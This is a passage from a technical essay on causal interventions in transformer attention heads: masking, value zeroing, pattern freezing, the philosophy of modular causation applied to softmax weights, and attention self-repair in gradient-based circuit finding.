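Zheng and colleagues compared score masking, value zeroing and value replacement on the same tokens to find out what the policy uses. The policy starts each plan from random noise and refines it in ten steps. At each step, the action tokens attend to one another and to a prefix made up of a beginning-of-sequence token, the images and the instruction. The simulated robot carries out the first five actions before the policy makes a new plan. The five household tasks included closing a fridge and turning on a microwave.

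Every plan starts from noise, so two runs on the same scene give different actions even without an intervention. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave each modified run the same observation and starting noise as an unmodified run. This control is imperfect over whole episodes because the hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting tiny differences can change how the robot touches an object. When the same policy was executed twice, 7 to 11% of episodes succeeded in one execution and failed in the other. They therefore compared each intervention only with unmodified episodes from the same execution.

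The beginning-of-sequence token looks like a typical attention sink. In the second layer it received 78% of the attention, and its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. Zeroing such a small value might therefore make little difference. The table gives the median change in the planned actions over 15 initial states and the number of successes in a separate test of 250 episodes.

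| Intervention on the first token | Median change in plan | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Score masking | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value replacement | 0.003 | 107 |

Zeroing the value changed the plan more than masking did in all 15 states. The change was large. In another sample of 24 runs, zeroing the value moved the plan by 0.235 on average, compared with 0.333 for starting from different noise. Replacing the value with one from another observation barely changed the plan. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the value acts as a bias that is roughly the same for every observation, so the policy depends on the value being present but not on its exact content.

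A token with a small value vector can still matter if it gets most of the attention weight. In the second layer, the first token's weight times the length of its value vector is about 0.57. The same product for all the language tokens together is at most about 0.69, which assumes their value vectors all point the same way. These are rough figures calculated from averages and medians.

### Why a local and a final measure can disagree

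Masking may have changed the plan less because the redistributed weight made up for what the first token had supplied. Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation. Let $B$ be the first token's contribution to the output of an attention layer, and $C$ what the other tokens add when they take over its weight. Both include the output matrix and the scaling that the policy applies afterwards. The immediate changes are then

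$$\Delta_{\text{zeroing}} = -B, \qquad \Delta_{\text{masking}} = C - B$$

Masking changed the attention layers by 5.67 on average, nearly twice the 2.96 for value zeroing, but it changed the final plan far less. The other tokens therefore did not replace the missing contribution. If they had, $C$ would be close to $B$ and masking would have changed almost nothing in the attention layers.

These averages leave out queries that gave the first token almost all their attention in any head, because rescaling the tiny remainder is numerically unstable. This excludes 2.8% of queries overall but about half of those in the second layer. Leaving them out probably makes the difference look smaller than it is, because masking in those heads replaces a very small value with values of ordinary size.

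A local measure of this kind gives the size of a change but not its direction, and later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than others. Suppose an attention layer's output has two coordinates and later layers use only the first. If masking changes the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 5, while value zeroing changes only the first, by 3, then masking makes the larger local change but value zeroing has 30 times the effect on later layers.

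The policy runs its 18 layers at each of the ten steps, so small shifts add up if they always point the same way. Larger shifts that vary between layers partly cancel. Removing a nearly constant value could plausibly cause consistent shifts, though the experiment did not test this.

Zheng and colleagues calculated the local changes from unmodified runs, so each layer received its normal input. In a run with an intervention, the altered residual stream also affects later layers and normalization, so the redistribution formulas cannot predict the final plan.

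### A larger change is not always worse

Value zeroing changed the plan most and also raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4). A second run showed a smaller gain, from 114 to 129 successes, and halving the value gave 128. On five reversed tasks, such as opening the fridge instead of closing it, successes rose from 99 to 118. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and Zheng and colleagues do not know what causes it. Masking raised the success rate by 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

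Interventions on the first and last action tokens also show that the size of a change in the executed actions does not reliably predict its effect on the success rate. Masking both tokens or zeroing their values changed the success rate by about three points, well within the range of chance. Replacing their values with those from another observation lowered it by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on the observation. The same replacement on two tokens near the start of the plan lowered it by 25 to 28 points, even though two of the three replacements on the first and last tokens changed the executed actions more.

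The comparison is not quite fair, because the robot carries out both early actions but never the last one. Zheng and colleagues also tried only value replacement on the early tokens, so the experiment does not show how the policy would perform if it read nothing there, which may well do less harm than reading misleading content.

### Pattern freezing

Replacing a token changes both its key and its value, and pattern freezing helps separate the two effects. Suppose a new word at A's position has an exponentiated score of 1 instead of 3 and a value of 0 instead of 1. The head's output falls from 0.2 to −0.125. If the experimenter freezes the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it falls only to −0.1. The new value therefore lowers the output by 0.3 under the old pattern, and letting the pattern change lowers it by another 0.025. The new key would lower the output by 0.2 if A kept its old value, so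 the 0.025 is not the effect of the key alone. The two effects depend on each other because the head multiplies weight by value.

An experimenter can also fix the weights at a pattern taken from elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues replaced the weights among the 50 action tokens, in every layer, with a profile that depended only on the distance between tokens. They kept each query's total weight on the action tokens unchanged, so its total weight on the prefix also stayed the same. For each of three tasks they used a profile estimated from the other two, and the robot succeeded in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 58 normally and only six with equal weights. On two further tasks, the distance profile reduced successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21 out of 50. This suggests that the policy needs little more than distance-based weights for some tasks, while others seem to need weights that respond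 to content.

More often, researchers freeze patterns to stop an intervention on one head from changing which tokens later heads attend to, as Anthropic does when tracing a model's computations. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, call this pattern-preserving ablation. They switched off one head at a time in small GPT-2 and Pythia models to test whether specialized attention heads explain why language models get better at predicting human reading times early in training and then get worse.

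After an ordinary zero ablation, later layers recompute their queries, keys and values. In the pattern-preserving version, Aoyama and Wilcox held every attention weight at its value from an unmodified run, so the intervention could change what later heads copied but not which positions they attended to. The two methods gave similar results, and Aoyama and Wilcox report the pattern-preserving ones.

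The choice of method did not matter in this study, but the study was a weak test of the difference. One of the five models had a single layer, so it had no later heads whose patterns could change, and the two methods were identical for it. Aoyama and Wilcox calculated 200 correlations between how specialized a head was and how much removing it improved the predictions of reading times, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A moderate difference between the methods could easily have left that conclusion unchanged.

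## Whether the dependence breaks modularity or reflects the choice of variables

An experimenter who alters the sink's key also changes the weights on A and B. From this one can argue that attention is not modular:

1. The weights are causal variables, since changing a weight can change the head's output.
2. In a modular system, an experimenter can set each causal variable without disturbing what governs the others.
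3. The weights of one query must sum to one.
4. So nobody can set one weight alone, and attention is not modular.

Philosophers and statisticians have studied the same difficulty with blood cholesterol, diets and the hours of the day, where parts also add up to a whole. Most of their reasoning carries over to transformers. It suggests that the argument against modularity fails as stated, because an experimenter can set one weight alone. A narrower problem remains, because the instruction "give A more attention" is incomplete until it specifies which keys lose attention.

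### The head as a system of equations

A causal model has one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes. For one query in one head, with $u_j$ for the exponentiated score of key $j$, the equations are

$$z_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad u_j = e^{z_j}, \qquad N = \sum_j u_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{u_j}{N}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention replaces the equation for the chosen variable with a constant and keeps all the other equations. The table shows this for three variables in the running example.

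| Variable set | Weight on sink | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A's exponentiated score, to 5 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Normalizer, to 20 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A's weight, to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every row, the equations the experimenter did not replace still hold. When A's exponentiated score is 5, B's weight is 1/12 instead of 1/10, but it is still B's exponentiated score divided by the normalizer. Redistribution is therefore ordinary downstream causation, in which A's score affects the normalizer and the normalizer affects B's weight.

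The last row contradicts the argument's conclusion, because A's weight changes and the other two don't. Weight deletion is the same intervention with zero in place of 0.4. The softmax equations make the weights of an unmodified head sum to one, but once an experimenter overrides one of those equations, the sum can be 1.1.

It is tempting to describe B's weight with a different equation:

$$a_B = 1 - a_{\text{sink}} - a_A$$

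The alternative equation always holds in unmodified runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar pair of models, which match on every observation but differ under intervention, to show that only one of them can describe the causal structure. Under the alternative equation, setting A's weight to 0.4 would reduce B's weight to zero. In a real network B's weight stays at 0.1, so the equation correctly summarises normal behaviour but misdescribes the mechanism that produces it. The argument against modularity works only if one treats the equation as part of that mechanism.

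However, a head passes this test easily. An experimenter can overwrite any intermediate result in a program that computes its results step by step, so the same reasoning would make almost any such program modular. Passing it shows that softmax competition is compatible with modularity, but not that a single attention weight is a useful unit for explaining what the head does.

### Two meanings of "weight"

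Whether the weights must sum to one depends on whether a weight is just the number by which the head multiplies a value or a share of the query's attention. Weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 would work as multipliers, but they cannot be shares because they sum to 1.1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two conceptions of intervention. On the looser one, an experimenter can simply set a variable to a value, whether or not such a change is possible. On the stricter one, the intervention must be possible, roughly in the sense that one can describe it coherently and work out what would follow. Overwriting a multiplier satisfies both, since the experimenter can write the new number into memory and run the rest of the network. Changing one share without changing any other satisfies only the looser one.

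Under James Woodward's conditions, an intervention to test whether one variable causes another must take full control of the first, affect the second only through the first, and leave the second's other causes unchanged. Overwriting A's weight after the softmax meets these conditions, but raising A's score does not meet them as a test of A's weight, because it also lowers the weights on the sink and B.

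Raising A's score by 0.44 brings its weight to 0.4 and raises the output by 0.114. Of that rise, 0.1 comes from A's larger weight and 0.014 from the smaller weight on B, whose value is negative. The change is still a valid intervention on A's *score*, since its whole effect on the output passes through that score.

### Where the extra weight comes from

If weights are shares, A can gain 0.1 only if its competitors lose 0.1 between them, but this doesn't determine how much each one loses. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe this kind of problem with an invented medical example. Researchers find that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, without knowing that it has two components, LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A doctor can bring a patient's total to a medium level with high LDL and low HDL, which gives a 0.8 probability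 of heart disease, or with low LDL and high HDL, which gives a probability of 0.1. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium could greatly raise or lower the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

In an attention head, setting A's share to 0.4 fixes the competitors' total at 0.6. As with total cholesterol, the effect of this total can depend on how it is divided. The table shows several ways of dividing it.

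| Source of A's extra 0.1 | Weight on sink | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both, in proportion to their weights | 0.514 | 0.4 | 0.086 | 0.314 |
| Sink, which also loses weight to B | 0.467 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.267 |

Raising A's score produces the proportional division. The last row shows the result of leaving A's score unchanged and lowering the sink's exponentiated score from 6 to 3.5. Lowering only B's score cannot bring A's weight to 0.4, since even masking B raises it only to 0.333. The experimenter has to change at least two scores to take the weight from the sink only or from B only.

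Depending on how the remaining 0.6 is divided, the output can be anything from −0.2 to 0.4. With 0.4 on the sink and 0.2 on B, the output is 0.2, the same as before. "More attention to A" can therefore raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Some manipulations are ambiguous but harmless. In a second version of the cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, so every way of reaching the medium level has the same effect on it. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate. To see when this happens in a head, let $\bar v$ be the weighted average of the competitors' values:

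$$o = a_A v_A + (1 - a_A)\,\bar v$$

The division of weight among the competitors affects the output only through $\bar v$. If B's value were 0, like the sink's, $\bar v$ would be 0 however the two shared the remaining weight, and the output would be 0.4. The effect on the output would then be determinate, but the effect on B's own weight would still be indeterminate. In the original example, the proportional division keeps $\bar v$ at −0.143, and the other divisions change it.

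Spirtes and Scheines discuss how to answer when someone asks for the effect of an ambiguous manipulation. One can give the whole range of effects, assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out the manipulation, or admit that the answer is unknown. It is misleading to give one result as if it were the only one. They warn that a randomized trial would lead to this mistake, because nothing in the trial would reveal that the result depended on how the doctors changed the total.

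Attention experiments run the same risk, but the experimenter can see every weight and report how each one changed. For example, Huynh and colleagues' result reflects the combined effect of less attention to the distracting images and more to everything else.

### Adding the constraint to the model

Ordinary causal models cannot represent a total alongside its parts, because they let an experimenter set all the variables at once, even to values that do not add up. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) therefore adds a constraint, which is a list of permitted combinations of values. A solution must satisfy both the causal equations and the constraint. Some variables may have no causal equation, and then only the constraint limits their values.

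They also introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. Suppose a model contains HDL, LDL, a third kind of cholesterol and their total, and diet determines each of the three kinds. If someone raises the total and leaves all the equations in place, the three kinds stay the same and no longer add up to the total, so the model has no solution. Disconnecting LDL gives exactly one solution, in which LDL rises by the whole difference. Disconnecting all three kinds gives many solutions, which is the ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines describe.

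The same treatment works for shares of attention. If the experimenter sets A's share to 0.4 and disconnects nothing, the equations still give 0.6 to the sink and 0.1 to B, so there is no solution. If the experimenter disconnects the sink's share, that share falls to 0.5 and the output is 0.3. If the experimenter disconnects B's share instead, B's share falls to 0 and the output is 0.4. If the experimenter disconnects both, the equations don't determine how the remaining 0.6 is split between the sink and B.

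The proportional division requires including the ratio of the sink's share to B's as a variable with its own equation. The experimenter then disconnects both shares but not the ratio, which stays at 6 to 1. Beckers and colleagues give a geometric example that works the same way. Suppose a point lies 3 units to the right of the origin and 4 above it, and someone sets the horizontal distance to 1.5. The point can slide sideways, which keeps the height at 4. It can slide towards the origin, which keeps the direction and halves the height to 2. Or it can move around a circle, which keeps the distance from the origin and raises the height to about 4.8. The three movements differ in which other quantity stays fixed.

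Beckers and colleagues regard their framework as a formal version of informal suggestions by Woodward. One of his papers on this theme, *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), considers properties that depend on others without being effects of them, as mental states may depend on brain states. Some philosophers conclude that the dependent properties have no effects of their own. Woodward replies that their arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. The analogous mistake in a head would be to require every other share to stay fixed while A's changes. That requirement is impossible to meet, so failing to meet it doesn't show that A's share has no effect. Holding the ratio between the competitors fixed is possible, and gives a definite answer about its effect.

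A constraint model is appropriate only if attention weights are understood as shares. If they are understood as multipliers, their sum follows from the softmax equations, and adding it as a separate constraint would rule out deleting a weight, which experimenters can do.

### Fixed totals and variable totals

Arnold, Berrie and colleagues (2020), in *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data*, distinguish two effects that "eating more fat" can refer to. The total effect comes from adding fat to a diet and leaving the rest alone, so that total energy rises. The relative effect comes from replacing other food with fat, so that total energy stays the same. Each may be of interest. For time use, only the relative effect exists, because every day has 24 hours and an extra hour of sitting must replace an hour of something else.

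A head's exponentiated scores resemble the diet, and its weights resemble the day. If the experimenter raises A's exponentiated score from 3 to 4 and leaves the others alone, the normalizer rises to 11 and the output rises to 0.273, which is a total effect. If the experimenter also lowers the sink's exponentiated score from 6 to 5, the normalizer stays at 10 and the output is 0.3. If the experimenter lowers B's from 1 to 0 instead, the output is 0.4. These last two are relative effects, and they match the first two rows of the table of divisions. A weight has only relative effects as long as the weights sum to one.

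Arnold and colleagues add that when a fixed total has just two parts, the parts are one variable. If time is divided only between sitting and activity, less sitting and more activity are the same change, so it makes little sense to ask which affected body weight. Similarly, in a head that reads only two keys, the attention weight on one determines the weight on the other, so "set A's weight to 0.4" has only one meaning.

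With more than two parts, the researcher has to choose how the others change when one does. In *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, Lundborg and Pfister (2023) study data such as the mix of bacteria in a person's gut, and their definitions require every hypothetical change to specify what happens to all the parts. To remove one part, they set it to zero and rescale the others to sum to one, which is exactly what score masking does to the weights of a head.

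For a small increase, Lundborg and Pfister suppose that the observed shares come from unobserved absolute amounts. They favour multiplying one amount by a factor over adding a fixed quantity to it, because the effect of adding on the shares depends on the unknown total. In a head, the exponentiated scores correspond to the absolute amounts, and raising a score multiplies its exponentiated score by a factor, so the increase they favour is a rise in score. In their formula, a part with share $a$ changes the composition at a rate of $2a(1-a)$, counting both gains and losses. For A this is 0.42, with a gain of 0.21 for A and a loss of 0.21 for the sink and B together, which agrees with the softmax derivatives.

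Lundborg and Pfister stress that their measures are statistical and can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose. A researcher studying a transformer has an advantage here because they know the attention head's equations.

Ailer, Müller and Kilbertus (2021), in *A Causal View on Compositional Data*, warn against treating indices of diversity as causes. The entropy of an attention pattern is such an index, since it measures how evenly a head spreads its weight. Swapping the weights on the sink and B leaves the entropy unchanged but moves the output from 0.2 to −0.3. A claim that "more diffuse attention" causes some behaviour is therefore incomplete in the same way as a claim about total cholesterol, because it doesn't specify which components changed.

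### Freezing the normalizer

An experimenter could try to remove the competition by holding the normalizer at 10 regardless of the scores. Each weight would then depend only on its own score. Raising A's exponentiated score from 3 to 4 would give weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and masking A would have the same effect as weight deletion.

Freezing the normalizer also makes the effects of masking different keys additive, which they are not in the normal head. With the normalizer fixed at 10, masking the sink does not change the output, masking A lowers it by 0.3, and masking both lowers it by 0.3.

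Freezing the normalizer removes competition between keys, but selecting only the runs in which it happens to be 10 introduces a new dependence between their exponentiated scores. No equation has been overridden in those runs, so if A's exponentiated score is 4, the others must add up to 6. Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)*, explain that selecting cases by their total creates a dependence between the parts even if they were independent before.

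A head with a frozen normalizer no longer computes an average, though. Suppose the text grows by forty keys, each with an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 1. The normal head then outputs 0.84. With the normalizer frozen at 10, the head outputs 4.2, more than four times the largest value it reads. Later layers might never have received an output this large in training.

A's weight still depends on its competitors when the normalizer is frozen. The normalizer is 10 because the sink contributes 6 and B contributes 1. If the sink's exponentiated score had been 16, the normalizer would have been frozen at 20, and A's weight would have started at 0.15. The same rise in A's score would then have had half the effect on the output. Freezing stops the other weights from responding to an intervention, but the size of the effect still depends on the competitors' scores when the normalizer was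 frozen.

### Scores or weights

We can describe the head in terms of scores to get modularity without overwriting anything after the softmax. For a single query, each score depends on its own key, and an experimenter can change one score without changing the rest. But interpretability researchers rarely make claims about scores. When they say that a head attends to the subject of a sentence or ignores an image, they are making claims about weights.

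Scores are a poor substitute because a score matters only relative to the other scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, and adding forty weak keys, as in the earlier example, removes most of A's weight without changing its score.

Weights have the opposite fault, since each one mixes a key's own match with the strength of its competitors. Berrie and colleagues discuss such ratios and trace the concern to the statistician Karl Pearson, who warned in 1897 that two ratios with the same denominator tend to be correlated even if their numerators are unrelated. Attention weights all share the normalizer as their denominator. If only the sink's score varies from one text to the next, the weights on A and B rise and fall in exact proportion, although neither key influences the other. Berrie and colleagues advise researchers to draw a causal graph containing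 both the parts and the quantities derived from them, and then to choose explicitly which to study.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, give a reason for keeping the normalizer in that graph. They defend the causal Markov condition, which says that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects carry further information about it. They argue that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects is already committed to this condition. A graph that contains only the weights and the output violates it, because the weights are correlated and none of them causes another. Adding the exponentiated scores and the normalizer removes the violation, because each weight's exponentiated score and the normalizer fully determine that weight.

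The head can also be described with two variables that an experimenter can each set to any value without changing the other. One is still A's weight, and the other is the ratio in which the sink and B divide the rest. Lundborg and Pfister use essentially these coordinates, with A's weight expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of $a_A/(1-a_A)$. In a head, raising A's score by 0.44 raises its log-odds by exactly 0.44.

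This works for only one key at a time. Describing B the same way requires B's share and the ratio between the sink and A. Three weights that sum to one have only two degrees of freedom, so no set of independent variables can contain all three. A researcher can define the effect of A's weight and the effect of B's weight, but only in separate experiments that hold different ratios fixed.

One might object that anyone can rescue modularity by picking convenient variables. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues more generally that interventionist theories of explanation lack effective constraints on which variables to use. Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, accepts that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions, but defends several criteria for preferring some over others. The choice is less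 arbitrary in an attention head than the objection suggests, because the scores, the normalizer and the weights are all steps in a known computation. People who describe the head by its weights and people who describe it by its scores will agree about the result of any fully specified experiment, and will disagree only about which experiments to call "changing the attention to A".

### Causation without modularity

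In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that a causal system need not be modular. One of her examples is a toaster in which a lever pushes the bread rack open. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in the working toaster moves the rack without moving the lever, yet the lever still causes the rack to move. Cartwright adds that if causation required modularity, it would apparently be impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse.

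Cartwright separates two senses of modularity. The first requires that there could be another system with the same laws except for one, which instead holds a particular variable at a fixed value. The second requires each effect to have its own cause, which can change it without directly changing anything else. Her argument is about the second sense, and she restricts it to linear systems. The softmax is not linear, but the distinction still applies to it. A head is modular in the first sense because an experimenter can replace the equation for any weight. In the second sense, the scores for a single query are modular but the weights are not, because no change to the scores can alter one weight and leave all the others the same.

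The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of modularity Cartwright discusses, points out that effects with a common cause usually differ in the other factors they need. The toaster's rack, for example, moves only if its bolts hold, so perhaps the bolts are a separate cause of its movement. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the machine a toaster of that design, not one of the causes at work inside it. Dividing by the normalizer is part of an attention head's design in much the same way. On this view, an experimenter who overwrites a single attention weight changes the head's design, as unbolting the rack changes the toaster's, and learns how the altered head behaves.

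An experimenter may want to raise A's weight without lowering the others, to see how later layers respond to more of A's value. Overwriting the weight is a reasonable way to do this, because later layers receive only the head's output. But the result is a poor guide to what the head would do with a text in which A matched the query better, because the other weights would then fall.

In their reply to Cartwright, *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward keep the link between causation and manipulation, but acknowledge that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and reconstruct it. The dispute matters less for attention heads than one might expect. A head satisfies modularity as a system of equations even if Hausman and Woodward are right about causation in general. If Cartwright is right, the weights can have effects even though each lacks a separate cause.

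Cartwright also argues that experiments do not need a separate cause for each effect. If a treatment influences the outcome by a second route, a researcher who knows the size of that influence can subtract it. After raising A's score, for example, an experimenter can subtract the 0.014 that came from the smaller weight on B. This second influence is often hard to measure in medicine, but in an attention head the softmax equations give it exactly, at least for the head's own output.

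## Why keys with similar content look unimportant one at a time

If a head reads the same content at two positions, masking either one may leave its output unchanged, because the softmax moves the masked key's weight to the other. An experimenter who masks keys one at a time will then conclude that neither matters. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It happens within a single softmax, whereas *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies self-repair in which later components compensate for an ablated head.

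### Two keys with the same value

Edin and colleagues illustrate the effect with three keys, here called C, D and E, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0.

| Masked keys | Weight on C | Weight on D | Weight on E | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so the zero for E stands for a tiny weight. With C and D masked, E is the only key left and receives all the attention weight.

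The masking formula implies this result, since masking a key has no effect on a head's output when the key's value equals that output. In the earlier example, the sink's value of 0.5 equaled the output only by coincidence, and masking A or B still changed the output. Here the two are equal for every key that gets appreciable attention, so every key looks unimportant when masked alone.

Value zeroing avoids this problem. Setting either C's or D's value to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and the two effects add up to the joint effect. Attention self-repair therefore hides the importance of scores and of the components that shape queries and keys, such as one that makes the head attend to C. A component that supplies the content at C would still look important.

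### Why the gradient vanishes

A large model has too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching from gradients. In attribution patching, they multiply the change they would make to an activation by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation. One backward pass computes all the gradients.

Let $y$ be the output of interest, such as the score of the predicted word, and let $G_k$ again be the rate at which it rises with the weight on key $k$. The softmax derivatives then give

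$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = a_j(1 - a_j)\,G_j - \sum_{k \neq j} a_j a_k\, G_k$$

The weights sum to one, so $1 - a_j$ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting that sum gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(G_j - G_k)$$

Each competing key contributes to the effect of changing key $j$'s score only through the difference between its own effect on the output and that of key $j$. If C's score rises a little, C gains weight and D loses almost the same amount. When C and D have equal effects on the output, the gain cancels the loss.

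Edin and colleagues turn this into a bound. They choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and assume that all keys with a weight above it have the same $G$. The terms for those keys then vanish, and each remaining weight is at most $\varepsilon$, so for any key $j$ above the threshold

$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\right| \le \varepsilon\, a_j \sum_{k:\, a_k \le \varepsilon} |G_j - G_k|$$

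Suppose C and D each have a weight of 0.495, E has a weight of 0.01, and we measure the head's own output. The gradient of that output is 1 with respect to C's weight, but only 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005, with respect to C's score. Masking C lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.98, while masking both C and D lowers it to 0. The joint effect is about 50 times the sum of the effects of masking C and D individually.

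The proof requires two keys to have equal effects on the output, which is a weaker condition than having equal values. Whether two keys are interchangeable may therefore depend on which output is measured. For example, keys that carry "Paris" and "Lyon" might be interchangeable when the model predicts a country but not when it predicts a city.

In a long text, the bound can be too loose to be useful, because the sum runs over every key below the threshold. If C and D each have a weight of 0.25, and a thousand other keys with values of 0 share the rest equally, each of the other keys has a weight of only 0.0005. But those thousand keys together hold half the weight, so the gradient for C is still 0.125. Self-repair is strong only when the similar keys hold nearly all the weight.

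### The firing squad

Edin and colleagues compare the situation to an example of Pearl's in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping either soldier alone would not have saved the prisoner, so someone who considers the soldiers one at a time would have to call both innocent. Only stopping both reveals their responsibility. This is a logical OR gate, because the prisoner dies if at least one soldier fires.

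The comparison with the two soldiers is exact for scores. Masking C does not change D's score, which is enough by itself to produce the output, just as the second soldier fires the same shot whatever the first one does, so C and D look like two sufficient causes. The comparison fits weights less well. Masking C doubles D's weight, so D seems to take over from C, whereas neither soldier fires twice to make up for the other.

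Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two simultaneous causes, each sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warned that interpretability researchers would systematically miss such causes if they ablated components one at a time. Nobody had then demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and Mueller thought that several causes of one effect would usually add up, so each would remain detectable. The cases that Edin and colleagues found a year later look like examples of overdetermination, at least for individual attention scores.

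One remedy is to search over sets of components. Mueller also recommends running the experiment in the opposite direction, by restoring a component in a run where the behaviour is absent. In the example, C and D both start masked and the output is 0. Unmasking either key raises the output to 1, so each looks fully responsible. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that corrupting components one at a time cannot recover a complete OR gate, while restoring them one at a time can. Restoring components one at a time fails for AND gates, where an effect needs several causes together. It also overstates the total effect in the example, since the separate effects of C and D sum to 2 while their joint effect is 1.

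### How often it happens

To look for attention self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues searched for cases that met the conditions of their proof. They ranked all attention weights by $a_j G_j$, the weight times its effect on the output. They then kept the sets of weights that contained at least one from the top 1% and had at least two keys with weights above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the standard deviation of $G$ across those keys was less than 0.1 times its mean.

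They then ablated the two largest scores in each case, separately and together. For Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They found similar results with other models and datasets, and when they ablated three scores instead of two. Raising the limit on the variation in $G$ from 0.1 to 0.2 added cases with weaker self-repair, as expected from the proof.

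Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200, depending on the model and the dataset. Gemma-2 2B, one of the models tested, has 208 heads, so it computes about 70,000 softmaxes for a text of 336 tokens, the average length in the fact-checking dataset. Even 1,200 cases would be less than 2% of those. But the search covered only softmaxes with at least one highly influential weight, which are the ones interpretability researchers most want to understand correctly.

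The selection also does not require the similar keys to hold most of the weight, so self-repair may be only partial in some of the cases. Edin and colleagues say that the thresholds serve only to produce a set of cases that can be counted. The experiment shows that attention self-repair is common, but it does not measure how much of a model's behaviour researchers misjudge as a result.

### A higher temperature in the backward pass

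Edin and colleagues propose changing only the gradient. The model runs normally, but in the backward pass they recompute each softmax with its scores divided by a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights. In the example, the weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The gradient formula then gives 0.031 for C instead of 0.005, because the larger weight on E makes the difference between C and E contribute more.

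The flattened gradient estimates the joint effect without calculating it directly. Edin and colleagues arrived at the method by trial, choosing what best matched the results of joint ablation, and they show that it matches those results better than ordinary gradients do. They chose a temperature of 2 based on results for one model on two datasets. A later comparison found that the best temperature varied between models and datasets, and that very high temperatures made the explanations worse.

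Their full method, GIM, makes two further changes to the backward pass. The first holds layer normalization's scaling factor constant, so the gradient leaves out how changing one component rescales all the others. The second halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, to correct for double counting. Suppose an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query and by 5 to give a key. The score is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. Without this correction, the gradient estimate of that effect is 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

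Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. The CPR score measures how much of the full model's performance the circuit retains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out connections that work against the right answer. GIM averaged 2.13, the next best method with a reported average scored 1.56, and random selection scored 0.27.

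A comparison with exact patching is more informative about the joint effect, though it is available for only three of the benchmark's combinations of model and task. Exact patching of one connection at a time has no gradient error, so it should score higher than GIM if single effects are what matter. It did score slightly higher for GPT-2 on a task about identifying people in a sentence (2.30 against 2.24), but it scored lower for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on both the same task (1.21 against 2.02) and multiple-choice questions (0.85 against 2.47). Evidently, measuring single effects exactly does not always lead to a good circuit.

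GIM only tied with the runner-up, at 0.07, on the benchmark's other score, which measures how closely circuits match the full model, regardless of whether a component helps or hurts. Edin and colleagues consider that score flawed because it penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components. They also acknowledge that GIM's lead on CPR may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

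### What the softmax change contributes

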